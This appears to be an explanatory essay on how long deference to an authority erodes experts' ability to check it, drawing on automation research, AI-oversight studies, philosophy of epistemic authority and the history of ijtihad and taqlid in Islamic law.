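# Long-run loss of independent expert judgment under deference to AI

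## What it means to check an authority, and why deference weakens it

Experts in every field rely on authorities. A physician looks up a dose in a handbook, a judge follows an earlier ruling, and a pilot lets the autopilot hold the altitude. The authority can be a person, a book, a school of thought or a machine. Experts mostly follow it for good reason, since it is usually right, but it is sometimes wrong and somebody has to notice. Whether a community can still notice such errors after years of following an authority is an old question in the history of law and medicine and in the psychology of automation. AI has revived the question because many plans for using AI safely depend on human oversight, meaning people's ability to monitor an AI system, judge its output, and correct or stop it.

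To defer to a source is to adopt its answer because the source gave it, without working through the reasons. An expert who judges independently reaches a conclusion from the evidence, so it could differ from the authority's. The two can look identical from outside. A radiologist who signs an AI's report without forming a view of the scan has deferred, even if a colleague who read the scan before opening the report reached the same conclusion.

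Checking capacity is a community's ability to detect and correct an authority's errors through its people, records, instruments and rules. Skilled people are only part of it, since they may lack records to check against or a rule that lets them publish a correction. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a narrower notion, "verification capacity", which is the skill that lets people detect a particular kind of error without the automated checker they normally use. Its advantage is that an organisation can test it by choosing an error, switching off the checker and seeing who finds the error.

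### The case for deferring

Following a more reliable source makes a person right more often. Suppose an authority answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions. The authority will be right on about 27 of those and the expert on about 7, so an expert who keeps her own answer whenever they disagree will be wrong almost four times as often as she is right in those cases.

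The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1988 that an expert who forms her own view first, then gives extra weight to a more reliable authority's, will make more mistakes than if she let the authority settle every case. Her rate of mistakes falls to the authority's where the extra weight leads her to adopt the authority's view, but stays as high as before where she keeps her own. Philosophers call this the track-record argument. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) quotes Raz's passage at length.

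Raz attached an important condition, that the expert has no other relevant information. As a check on the authority, the invented expert can help only on the 7 questions where she is right and the authority is wrong. If she always follows the authority, she gets all 7 wrong. If she can tell even roughly which questions they are, she can do better than the authority.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

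Raz was writing about political authority, and Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends his idea to belief. On her preemption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it that "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them. She holds that I am entitled to treat someone this way if I conscientiously judge either that believing what they believe is more likely to get me the truth than working it out myself, or that the resulting belief is more likely to survive my later reflection. I still have my other reasons, but they no longer count toward what I believe, just as a driver at a red light still knows that she is in a hurry but no longer counts it in deciding whether to stop.

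Lackey thinks experts should be advisors instead. Their word is evidence to weigh with everything else one knows, as jurors weigh expert witnesses from both sides. She defends this total-evidence view with three replies to the track-record argument. First, Zagzebski allows that an authority can lose its standing by giving an outrageous instruction, such as a doctor's prescription of 4,000 pills an hour. But a patient can find that outrageous only by weighing it against what she already believes about pills. Second, an authority's word could be strong enough to outweigh all other reasons every time, which would give the same answers as preemption without replacing those reasons. Third, a person who follows the authority except when she knows it is wrong, or finds what it says highly doubtful, will do better than one who always follows it.

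That last reply matters most for checking, but the exception helps only people whose background knowledge is good enough to trigger it in the right cases. *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger's (2022) survey of the debate, describes a middle position on which preemption is sometimes appropriate, for instance when a person is completely clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. Experts are not clueless, at least to begin with. But Lackey warns that people who have screened off all other evidence for years have little to fall back on if they then have to reject the authority, because they never gathered the evidence or heard the opposing arguments.

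Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, brings the dispute to machines. He thinks preemption is especially tempting with AI because some systems are so accurate, and especially risky because they often give no reasons and show no hesitation when they are wrong. His own rule has the user withhold deference on any of four grounds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI;
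- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. Lange expects this rule to limit the atrophy of expertise, because experts have to stay active enough to spot any of the four grounds for overturning the AI's answer, which keeps up their skill.

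The rule probably cannot do this when the expert's own reasons rarely change the answer. Lange shows what experts must do to follow his rule properly, but not whether they will keep doing it. If one of the four grounds turns up in one case out of 200, an expert who skips the search in the other 199 gets the same answers faster. An expert can also establish the first three grounds without working through the case, by reading a validation report, an error log or a second opinion. Only the fourth requires the kind of thinking that exercises the skill. A habit of reaching one's own conclusion before looking at the AI's, even when the two nearly always match, would preserve practice, but neither theory of justified belief guarantees that habit.

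### Two invented examples

In an invented example, an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong, and an expert reviews them all. While her skills are in practice, she catches half of the errors, and 100 get through. After some years of mostly agreeing with the AI, she catches a tenth, and 180 get through. The share of cases that end correctly falls from 99.0% to 98.2%.

Nobody sees this loss in individual cases, because in each of the 80 additional failures the AI and the expert agree, just as they do in thousands of cases where both are right. An audit could miss it too. In a random sample of 500 finished cases, an auditor would expect 5 errors before the decline and 9 after it, a difference that chance can easily produce. Planting 100 known errors would show the decline much more clearly, because the expert would catch about 50 before it and about 10 after. Gan and Gan recommend tests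 like this, but they also recommend counting false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

The AI may still be worth having. If the expert working alone used to get 500 of the 10,000 cases wrong, 180 errors is a large improvement. The weakness becomes clear when the AI gets worse. If a change in the cases raised its errors to 1,000, the practised reviewer would let 500 through, while the unpractised one would let through 900.

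Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this trade-off, in which an organisation chooses how much human practice to pay for. A better automated checker makes additional human skill less useful while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their simulation, moving from the least to the most informative checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3%. But when the checker first fails, the organisation with the most informative checker detects 21.5% of errors, while the one with the least informative detects 75.0%. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of the errors, yet they are still better off on average. Retraining starts at once and narrows the gap to 6 points after ten periods, but it does not undo the harm from errors missed in the meantime.

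Adding reviewers helps only if they check the work themselves. In another invented example, five reviewers each catch half of all errors. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss an error is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If four of them copy the fifth, the group misses the same 50% of errors she does, though the file still carries five signatures. If two check for themselves and three copy, the group still misses 25%.

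This is shared error, a mistake that several apparent checks all make because they depend on the same source. It can happen even when colleagues don't copy each other. Gan and Gan note that a human reviewer and a second AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. The essay *Dangers of deference* (2022) adds that people who borrow an opinion don't get the detail behind it, so they cannot update it properly on new evidence. People who expect to defer anyway also have less reason to look for evidence. The four copyists are therefore badly placed to correct the fifth, even after new evidence contradicts her.

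### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation erodes operators' skill in industrial control rooms. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which demands more skill than running it normally. But because the machine handles normal running, they no longer get the practice that maintained their skill.

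In Bainbridge's account, an experienced operator changes a setting with few actions and the plant moves smoothly to the new level, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth. An operator who was once experienced but has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may now perform like the novice. Diagnosis suffers as well, because people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this sort of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

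A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor it by judging whether those decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The argument is strongest where the only way to check a decision is to make it again. Some answers are much easier to check than to find, and in those cases a weaker judge can still catch a stronger authority's mistakes.

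She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator, though a simulator can't prepare them for faults that nobody has anticipated. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the same argument about AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little human direction. It adds that people who use agents from the start may never develop the skills needed to oversee them.

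### Lost skill, unlearned skill and automation bias

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a tool or another party now does the work. People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place because a tool did the work during their training. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call this "upskilling inhibition", while *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* uses the blunter term "never-skilling". A deskilled physician has a skill to brush up and may remember having been better, whereas a cohort that never learned has no earlier performance of its own to compare with.

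Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output (a commission error) or missing what the machine missed (an omission error) while using it, according to the standard definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*. It can affect people whose skill is intact. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no software. Loss of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the comparison is with people doing the same task unaided in the same experiment.

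Missing skills and automation bias show up in different tests. Unassisted performance, how well a person does the task without the AI or automation, reveals a skill that someone has lost or never had. A person with strong automation bias can still perform well unassisted, because their mistakes appear only when the tool is running and wrong. Practice can restore a skill, but Gan and Gan report that training and instructions have not prevented automation bias, even among experts. They also distinguish the expert who is competent and sceptical but has not been following the situation. The manual operators Bainbridge describes used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

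Losing skill can also keep people dependent on an authority that no longer deserves their trust. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modelled a population whose members work either by their own skill or with AI. They tend to copy successful peers, and they gain skill by practising and lose it by relying on the AI. If full expert skill is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, independent work spreads again only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32, at the model's default speed of learning. This is because anyone who gives up the AI starts with almost no skill and has to keep practising until they do well enough for others to copy them. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that AI-assisted work is worth the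 same whoever does it.

### Four questions for any community of experts

Evidence on how deference affects people's ability to check an authority comes from very different groups: medieval Muslim jurists, anatomists who followed Galen, airline pilots, an accounting team that lost its software, endoscopists, people learning a skill with AI at hand, Go players, mathematicians and the supervisors of AI agents. Asking the same four questions about each group makes them comparable.

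1. What did the experts defer to? A fixed text and a program that its makers keep changing go wrong in different ways.
2. What could they still check, and against what? A second opinion counts for little if it rests on the same source as the first.
3. How would a loss of skill have shown? If nobody tested unassisted performance, or recorded it before the change, a lack of reported decline is weak evidence that there was none.
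4. What protected the skill, or restored it? It might be a rule requiring practice, a rival school, a new instrument, or work that the authority could not do.

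## Did Muslim jurists stop reasoning for themselves? The "closing of the gate of ijtihad"

Sunni Muslims, the majority of Muslims, have four surviving schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafiʿi and Hanbali. The schools are named after the eighth- and ninth-century jurists Abu Hanifa, Malik, al-Shafiʿi and Ibn Hanbal. A school here means a body of legal doctrine together with the scholars who teach and defend it. Some jurists served as judges, and others were muftis, who answered legal questions from judges and the public with written opinions (fatwas).

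A jurist reasons from four sources: the Quran, the Sunna (the Prophet's example, as Muslims know it from reports called hadith), the consensus of qualified jurists, and analogy. The Quran and the hadith contain some rulings and hints at the reasons for them, but they are not a legal code, so jurists need analogy to decide new cases. In the textbook example, the Quran forbids wine, the jurist works out that the reason is intoxication, and he extends the ban to another drink that intoxicates. The difficult step is finding the right reason, because one text may suggest several.

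Ijtihad is a qualified jurist's full effort to derive a ruling from this evidence, and a jurist qualified to make it is a mujtahid. Taqlid, literally "imitation", is the practice of following another jurist's or school's view, and a person who does so is a muqallid. Jurists changed what they meant by all four words over the centuries, which is much of the reason it is hard to tell whether they stopped thinking for themselves.

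### Schacht's account

The historian Joseph Schacht gave the best-known version of the "closing of the door of ijtihad" in 1964. He wrote that by about 900, the scholars of all the schools felt they had settled every essential question. In his account, a consensus gradually formed that nobody was qualified to reason independently any longer, and that jurists could only explain, apply and at most interpret the existing doctrine. Other historians told much the same story, and H. A. R. Gibb had written in 1947 that the early scholars considered the gate closed for good.

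If Schacht was right, a whole legal profession agreed to stop checking its founders' work. Some historians used the closure to explain how the law stayed free of government interference, and others used it to explain a supposed cultural decline. They dated the closure anywhere from the tenth century to the thirteenth.

### Hallaq's reply

Hallaq (1984), in *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?*, went through the legal literature in chronological order and concluded that the gate had closed neither in theory nor in practice. One explanation for the closure had been that jurists set the qualifications for ijtihad so high that no human being could meet them. Hallaq answered it with the list drawn up by Ghazali (died 1111), a Shafiʿi and one of the most famous scholars in Islamic history. Ghazali's mujtahid must:

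1. know the 500 Quranic verses that bear on law, though he need not memorise them;
2. know how to find the relevant hadith, for which a reliable copy of one standard collection is enough;
3. know the existing rulings and the points of consensus or, failing that, make sure that his opinion does not contradict a renowned jurist's;
4. know the methods for deriving rulings from texts;
5. know Arabic, though he need not master it completely;
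6. know enough about abrogation, the cancelling of one text by another, to show that the text he relies on still stands;
7. check that a hadith is authentic, though he may accept any that Muslims already accept as reliable.

Even this was required only of jurists who wanted to practise ijtihad across the whole law. Someone who wanted to work on family law, or on a single divorce case, needed to know only the methods and texts for that problem. Most later theorists agreed that competence could be partial. They also held that a mujtahid who erred committed no sin and earned one reward in heaven, while one who was right earned two.

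Modest qualifications for ijtihad don't show that anyone met them, and the theory also restricted when a qualified jurist could use it. Basri (died 1044), who wrote the earliest complete account of the qualifications that Hallaq could find in print, did not allow a jurist to reinvestigate a case if someone had already derived the ruling. Hallaq himself describes a mujtahid with a new case as searching the works of renowned jurists first, and turning to the Quran and the Sunna only if he finds nothing there. Under rules like these, ijtihad is mainly a way of answering new questions, and a community could be good at that while discouraging jurists from finding mistakes in old answers.

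But some jurists did overrule the founders. Hallaq lists six from the tenth century who openly departed from their schools. One of them, al-Dariki, would think about a question for a long time and then often rule against both Abu Hanifa and al-Shafiʿi. When people objected, he recited a hadith with its chain of transmitters back to the Prophet and said it was better to follow the hadith. Al-Istakhri, a Shafiʿi, reached rulings at odds with every school. In the next century Ibn ʿAqil, a Hanbali in Baghdad, insisted that an opinion needed textual evidence and that Ibn Hanbal's word was not enough. His biographer recorded more than twenty opinions that only Ibn ʿAqil held.

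Other jurists probably hid their independence. By the end of the tenth century, jurists had tacitly agreed that nobody should found a new school. A jurist who credited his own idea to an old master avoided attack and got others to consider it. Ibn Hanbal, for example, answered his pupils' questions but left no legal system. Later Hanbalis built one and attributed it to him. Counting only open disagreements would therefore underestimate how much these jurists worked out for themselves.

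Hallaq also searched the sources and found no mention of a closed gate, or of anything like it, before about 1100. Silence is often weak evidence, but he took this one seriously because eleventh-century jurists wrote at length about a related and awkward fact, that the caliphs could no longer practise ijtihad as political theory required. If the jurists could no longer practise it either, they would very likely have written about that too.

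Jurists were worrying about a loss of skill before anyone spoke of a gate, though. Juwayni (died 1085), Ghazali's teacher, discussed what Muslims should do in an age without mujtahid muftis, and said the description "almost fits this age". He feared that if students kept settling for superficial learning, the scholars would soon die out and leave only their books. Hallaq fairly stresses the "almost", and points out that Juwayni elsewhere asks readers to imagine the extinction of mujtahids as a hypothetical situation.

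### Ibn ʿAqil and the missing experts

The first debate on the subject that Hallaq found is in Ibn ʿAqil's notebooks. A Hanafi jurist in Baghdad asked him where the mujtahids were, and said that the lack of them closed "the gate of judgeship". He meant that if judges have to be mujtahids and there are none, nobody can be a judge. Ibn ʿAqil turned the Hanafi's own doctrine against him:

1. The Hanafi holds that when a judge is not a mujtahid, his ruling is invalid until a mujtahid certifies it.
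2. He also claims that there are no mujtahids left.
3. If both are true, nobody can certify anything, and every ruling of every court is invalid.
4. But the Hanafi accepts that the courts' rulings are valid.
5. So some mujtahid must be certifying them, and his claim that there are none is false.

His second argument was that there must always be mujtahids, because only their agreement counts as consensus. Without them, consensus would lapse, which would mean that God had taken away one of the infallible sources of the law, and neither man would accept that.

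The first argument is valid, but it shows only that the Hanafi could not keep all three of his beliefs. Ibn ʿAqil wanted him to give up the claim about mujtahids. He could have given up the rule about certification instead, and later Hanafis did something close to that. *Rethinking the Concepts of Ijtihād and Taqlīd in the Ḥanafī Tradition* (Sarıtaş, 2025) describes works of legal theory that let a jurist who was not a mujtahid issue fatwas based on a dead mujtahid's opinions, provided he knew that mujtahid's method and evidence. Under that rule, the courts can continue without any living mujtahids.

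The argument doesn't test whether any particular jurist was competent. A legal system that needs certificates will find people to sign them, and we can't tell from the signatures whether the signers would have caught a bad ruling. The argument from consensus has the same gap, since it infers that the people must exist because the law requires them.

A case from the western end of the Muslim world shows how a legal system could manage with few experts. Hallaq (2001), in *Authority, Continuity, and Change in Islamic Law*, discusses a question that jurists in Tangier sent to Ibn Rushd of Cordoba a year before his death in 1126. Ibn Rushd was the leading Maliki jurist of his day and the grandfather of the philosopher Averroes. They asked him about the status of rulings by a judge who was only a muqallid, in a region with no mujtahid. Ibn Rushd replied that such a judge could rule on cases that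 Maliki law had already worked out. For a case without precedent, the judge had to consult a mufti capable of ijtihad, wherever that mufti lived, and if he decided it himself his ruling was open to review. Judges near and far did write to Ibn Rushd, whose collected fatwas fill three volumes. The weakness of this arrangement is that a judge who wrongly thinks an old ruling covers a new case has no reason to consult a mufti.

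### Can an age run out of mujtahids?

The Arabic phrase for the closing of the gate, *insidad bab al-ijtihad*, doesn't name anyone who closes it. Hallaq thinks this reflects the jurists' view that ijtihad was a duty, so no one had the authority to abolish it and it could end only if the people capable of it died out. They often cited a hadith that God removes knowledge "when scholars pass away", rather than by taking it from living people. Ignorant leaders are then left to give judgments without knowledge and lead others astray. On this view, the capacity to check judgments is in people, and books can outlast it, as Juwayni feared they would.

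Whether there could be a time when nobody was capable of ijtihad became a standard topic of legal theory after Amidi (died 1234) gave it its own section. The Hanbalis and some Shafiʿis said this was impossible. They cited three hadith promising that learned men would guide the community until the Day of Judgement. They also argued that ijtihad is a communal duty, so everyone is at fault unless somebody performs it. If nobody could, the whole community would be in error, which Sunnis hold is impossible, and new cases would go unanswered.

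Amidi replied with five hadith predicting that the scholars would disappear. He also denied that ijtihad is a duty when people can rely on rulings handed down in an unbroken chain from earlier generations. Taftazani (died 1388) added that nobody can be at fault for failing to do what no living person can do. These replies address blame better than they address the practical problem. Old rulings will cover most cases, but they give no guidance on a question that earlier generations never faced, or on what to do when an old ruling was wrong.

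Many jurists took positions in between. Subki (died 1369) accepted that mujtahids could die out but said nobody had proved that they had. Isnawi (died 1370) rejected an earlier Shafiʿi's statement that there were none in his time, using much the same argument from consensus as Ibn ʿAqil. Rafiʿi (died 1226) had written that Muslims "seem to agree" that there were no mujtahids at present. This stunned Zarkashi (died 1392), who pointed out that the question was a well-known dispute between the Shafiʿis and the Hanbalis. Hallaq notes that supporters of taqlid nearly always wrote that people seemed to agree, and argues that they would have dropped the "seem" if they had had a real consensus to cite. Much later, Shawkani (died 1839) found a logical flaw in any such consensus, since only mujtahids can form one and the people who claimed it described themselves as muqallids.

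The dispute continued because writers used the same terms in different senses. When Ghazali said that independent mujtahids were extinct, he meant men who could found a school, as Abu Hanifa had. Some later writers quoted him as if he had meant mujtahids of every kind. Some authors used "absolute mujtahid" for the founder of a school, and others used it for a master of one school's law. Suyuti (died 1505) claimed the title in the second sense, but many of his contemporaries in Egypt understood it in the first and thought he was ranking himself with al-Shafiʿi. They disliked this, as well as his habit of calling his opponents fools.

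Hallaq has shown that there was no agreed closure around 900 and no undisputed one later. But he also reports that recognised mujtahids became very few after about 1500, that most jurists considered themselves muqallids, and that some thought it heretical for anyone still to attempt ijtihad. Islamic Law Blog's *Scholarship in Plain English* (2017) reports that scholars still disagree over whether ijtihad died out completely, though taqlid clearly became the dominant method.

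Sarıtaş challenges Hallaq's account of this later period. To show that ijtihad continued in practice, Hallaq cites jurists who broke with their school or its founder. But jurists kept doing that after 1500. If it counts as ijtihad, Hallaq has no good explanation for why nearly everyone had by then come to believe that there were no mujtahids.

### Following an opinion for its proofs

A better explanation starts with what the jurists themselves meant by taqlid. El Shamsy (2008), in *Rethinking taqlid in the early Shafi'i school*, objects that modern scholars have tended to invent their own definition and use it to "unmask" early jurists as muqallids, including some who plainly did not see themselves that way. He goes back to al-Shafiʿi (died 820), who made the rejection of taqlid central to his legal theory.

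Al-Shafiʿi had studied under Malik, who treated the practice of Medina, the Prophet's city, as the guide to the law. Al-Shafiʿi objected that nobody could check a ruling against that practice. One of his examples was a runaway slave who had committed theft. The slave's owner, Ibn ʿUmar, a Companion of the Prophet, wanted his hand cut off. The governor refused, so Ibn ʿUmar had it done himself. The Malikis held that a runaway slave should lose his hand for theft, which contradicted the governor, and that an owner may not carry out a punishment the authorities have not approved, which contradicted Ibn ʿUmar. Their position therefore conflicted with the practice of Medina, whichever man represented it. Al-Shafiʿi concluded that the Malikis were calling their own opinions "practice".

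Al-Shafiʿi's followers then had to explain why they followed him. *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950) recounts that the school's earliest handbook, by his student Muzani, opens by acknowledging that al-Shafiʿi had forbidden anyone to follow him or anyone else. According to Sarıtaş's summary, El Shamsy explains that until the thirteenth century Shafiʿis used "taqlid" for adopting a view without giving evidence for it. They used *ittibaʿ* (following) when a jurist adopted another's position because he judged its proofs to be stronger, and they considered their own work on al-Shafiʿi's opinions to be *ittibaʿ*.

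This distinction is close to the one between deference and independent judgment. A Shafiʿi who had weighed the proofs and agreed with al-Shafiʿi had not deferred to him, even if he agreed every time. But it is very hard to verify that a jurist had weighed the proofs, because his writing would look much like that of a jurist who had learned the conclusion together with its standard proofs. A jurist whose school forbade taqlid also had a strong reason to describe his own practice as something else.

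### The same work under another name

Sarıtaş makes a similar argument about the Hanafis, with more detail about how they classified jurists. He argues that Hanafi jurists worked in much the same way from the tenth century to the sixteenth, but that what they were called changed. Until the thirteenth century, Hanafis called a trained jurist a mujtahid even if he spent his life working within Hanafi doctrine, but by the sixteenth they called the same sort of jurist a muqallid.

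In the earlier period, a jurist's standing depended on whether he could judge the opinions he used. Jassas (died 981) divided people into mujtahids and laypeople, with no class of jurists in between. Samarqandi (died 1144) allowed taqlid only to laypeople and law students. He said that a mujtahid did not need to know the school's accumulated rulings, but that in practice people became mujtahids by studying them. After that, a jurist had to follow his own ijtihad rather than anyone else's. Sadr al-Shahid (died 1141) distinguished the mujtahid from the transmitter, who had memorised the opinions accurately and could pass them on but could not choose between them. Only the mujtahid could issue a fatwa, and it was still his own ijtihad if he agreed with Abu Hanifa. Hanafi books of the time often repeated the saying that nobody may issue fatwas on the school's opinions without knowing their foundations.

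Sarıtaş found the same usage in the court record of a deputy judge's ruling. Many unmarried young men in eleventh-century Central Asia had sworn oaths of the form "if I marry her, she is divorced", sometimes worded to cover every woman they might ever marry. Hanafi law treated the oath as binding, so these men could never have a lasting marriage, but Shafiʿi law treated it as void. Hanafi judges therefore appointed a Shafiʿi deputy to hear these cases. For the ruling to be valid on every Hanafi view, they had to let him decide by his own ijtihad. In the record, the deputy states that he deliberated, exercised ijtihad and found the oath void.

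That was the standard Shafiʿi position, and the Hanafi judge had chosen a Shafiʿi deputy to get it. Sarıtaş takes the document as proof that the court still regarded a jurist as practising ijtihad when he adopted his own school's established view. The document is convincing evidence of how the term was used, but poor evidence of independent judgment, since everyone in the courtroom knew what the deputy would find.

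Training would have pushed jurists towards agreement even when they were sincere. The Hanafi theorists held that each legal question has one correct answer, which the jurist tries to discover, and Sarıtaş compares this to solving an equation. But the jurist had learned his method from Hanafi rulings, so he would tend to reach the Hanafi answer. Dabusi (died 1039), who blamed taqlid on laziness, told imitators that if they did the work themselves they would probably reach a similar conclusion. He meant this as encouragement, but it also explains how a shared error could survive, since jurists who each reasoned carefully from the same rulings might all miss a mistake in them.

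From the late twelfth century some Hanafis began to say that no mujtahids were left. Their books now recognized jurists who were not mujtahids, and kept the term "absolute mujtahid" for the founders. To issue fatwas, a muqallid had to be able to understand the evidence for an opinion and weigh that opinion against others, abilities that had once made someone a mujtahid.

### Seven ranks of jurists

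Kamālpashazāde (died 1533), who headed the Ottoman religious establishment, expressed the later view in a ranking of jurists that Hanafis copied for centuries. Hallaq's 2001 book gives the full ranking.

| Rank | What the jurist can do | Whom Kamālpashazāde placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Establish legal principles and derive rulings from the four sources | The founders of the four schools |
| 2 | Differ from the founder on particular rulings while keeping his principles | Abu Yusuf and Shaybani, Abu Hanifa's students |
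| 3 | Use ijtihad only on cases that the founder did not address | Tahawi, Karkhi, Sarakhsi |
| 4 | Resolve ambiguities in existing rulings, as a muqallid | Jassas |
| 5 | Choose the stronger of two existing rulings | Quduri, Marghinani |
| 6 | Tell authoritative opinions from weak ones | The authors of the standard manuals |
| 7 | None of these things | Poorly trained jurists |

Jassas, who had recognised no kind of jurist except the mujtahid, was thus classed as a muqallid more than five centuries after his death. So was Quduri (died 1036), who had insisted that a judge must be a mujtahid.

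The number of ranks had also grown. Ghazali's writings imply three, jurists two centuries later listed five, and by the sixteenth century there were seven. In his 1984 article Hallaq points out that the top three ranks were the same in the lists of five and seven, and that the new ranks came from dividing up the jurists below them. He links this to a growing belief that most jurists were only muqallids. Jurists in the lowest of the five ranks had at least memorised the school's doctrine and understood its details, but the lowest of the seven was for jurists who could not tell "the thin and the fat" apart, who had surely existed before but had not been given a rank.

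Hallaq argues in the later book that a ranking like this built up a school's authority as well as describing its members. It linked the founder directly to revelation and derived every later jurist's authority from his. This required jurists to forget how much the founders had taken from earlier scholars. Ibn Rushd's much earlier scheme had no such hierarchy. He listed three groups, starting with the weakest, gave the founder no rank of his own, and held that the qualifications of a mufti "do not change with the changing of times". A later jurist who measured himself against Kamālpashazāde's first rank was comparing himself with men whose achievements his school had exaggerated, so part of the decline he saw came from that exaggeration.

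### Whether the jurists' own testimony can settle it

Jurists had reasons to talk about decline that had little to do with legal skill. Eleventh-century Muslims widely believed the world had been getting worse since the Prophet's generation, and Hallaq thinks the collapse of political authority did more to spread this belief than anything that had happened to the law. School loyalties also played a part. Hanbalis said mujtahids must always exist and went on recognising them, while later Hanafis believed there were none and withheld the title even from people who seemed to have earned it. The historian Jabarti, writing in Egypt in the early nineteenth century, says his father abandoned taqlid and could derive the law for himself, but never calls him a mujtahid.

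Confidence is no better as a measure. Suyuti wanted to be the "renewer" of his century. A hadith promised one at the turn of every hundred years, and a renewer had to be a mujtahid. Hallaq counts the unbroken line of renewers as evidence that mujtahids never died out. But people who expect a renewer every century will find one, and Muslims sometimes disagreed about who it was. Most of those given the title belonged to the Shafiʿi school, whose leading scholars were keenest on the idea.

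Sarıtaş's evidence is stronger because he looks at what jurists did as well as at what they called themselves. If he is right that the work stayed nearly the same, the later jurists' modesty does not show that they had lost any skill, but it doesn't follow that they had much. The sixteenth-century jurists may have been more independent than the word "muqallid" suggests, or the tenth-century ones may already have been mostly deferring, despite the title "mujtahid". The Shafiʿi deputy and his oath would fit either reading. Sarıtaş also relies mainly on books of theory and on rules about who could hold office, which are better evidence of what jurists were supposed to be able to do than of how well they did it.

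The change of name could also have mattered in itself. Samarqandi's trained jurist had a duty to follow his own conclusion. Ibn al-Salah (died 1245), a Shafiʿi, described a jurist who could perform ijtihad on new cases but, where the founder had already ruled, had to adopt that ruling without looking for evidence against it. Two jurists with the same training would act differently under these two rules if they came across a hadith that contradicted the founder. The second might be able to see the mistake, but his school did not permit him to look for it. A community can become less able to catch mistakes in this way before any of its members become less skilled.

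A fairer test would be to follow one kind of question through several centuries of fatwas and see how often jurists changed an accepted answer, and on what grounds. Hallaq wrote in 1984 that the fatwa collections were not yet organized well enough for this. He describes one such dispute, from a time when almost nobody claimed to be a mujtahid. In the sixteenth-century Ottoman Empire, people were setting up charitable endowments in cash. The Hanafi school had long prohibited these because of their link with interest, and the only early authority in favour was Zufar, a student of Abu Hanifa whose opinion the school had classed as weak and then abandoned. The jurist Abu al-Saʿud revived that opinion. With no clear text or consensus to rely on, he argued by analogy, somewhat crudely in Hallaq's view, and his opponents answered with analogies and hadith of their own.

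So Ottoman jurists could still reopen a settled ruling and argue about it from the sources. But they did it because the empire was already using cash endowments and needed them to be lawful, so the episode is weaker evidence on whether anyone would have noticed a mistaken ruling that caused no inconvenience.

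## How Muslim scholars worked within imitation, and how some argued against it

Two merchants who sign a contract want to know in advance how a judge will read it. If every judge derived the law for himself from the Quran and the hadith, the merchants could not know, because well-trained jurists often reached different answers from the same texts. Several historians now explain taqlid as a solution to this problem. They see it as partly a choice about how courts should work, regardless of how capable the jurists of the time were.

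### Handbooks and predictable rulings

In *The Social Logic of Taqlīd and the Rise of the Mukhtaṣar*, Fadel (1996) objects that historians of taqlid have assumed ijtihad was a superior kind of reasoning. He argues that taqlid made court rulings more predictable by limiting the discretion of judges and muftis. Judges and muftis worked from the mukhtasar, a short handbook in which a jurist set out his school's positions. A judge with a handbook did not have to search through centuries of conflicting opinions, or choose between them himself, before ruling on an ordinary case.

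Fadel put the argument more sharply in a lecture on late medieval Maliki handbooks, according to the summary in the Program in Islamic Law's *Islamic Legal Genres* (2021). A jurist practises ijtihad alone, by his own mental effort, so nobody else can evaluate the opinion he reaches. A society whose jurists all practised ijtihad would therefore have no positive law, meaning settled rules that people can look up and officials must apply even if they disagree.

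Suppose judges in two neighbouring towns hear the same dispute over a lame mule, and only one lets the buyer return it. If both have sincerely practised ijtihad, neither losing party can show that his judge made a mistake. But if both must follow a handbook that allows the return, the judge who refused it is wrong, and anyone who can read the handbook can show this. Deference to a fixed text therefore gives ordinary people a new way to check a judge.

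Scholars did criticise mujtahids, so Fadel goes too far if he means that nobody could. Al-Shafiʿi attacked the Malikis' reasoning about the runaway slave, and Ibn ʿAqil demanded textual evidence for Ibn Hanbal's opinions. Such critics could show that an argument was bad, but they could not make their opponents adopt the critics' ijtihad instead. The handbook gave both sides a common standard, which made it easy to see whether a judge had followed the school, but not whether the school was right.

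Ibrahim (2016) argues in *Rethinking the Taqlīd Hegemony* that jurists had to work hard to set up this arrangement. Between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries, they transformed the founders' views and sorted muftis and judges into ranks that nobody had envisaged earlier. They justified the ranks by saying that the mujtahids had died out. If Ibrahim is right, jurists had an institutional reason to complain of decline, so their complaints are even weaker evidence that anybody had lost a skill.

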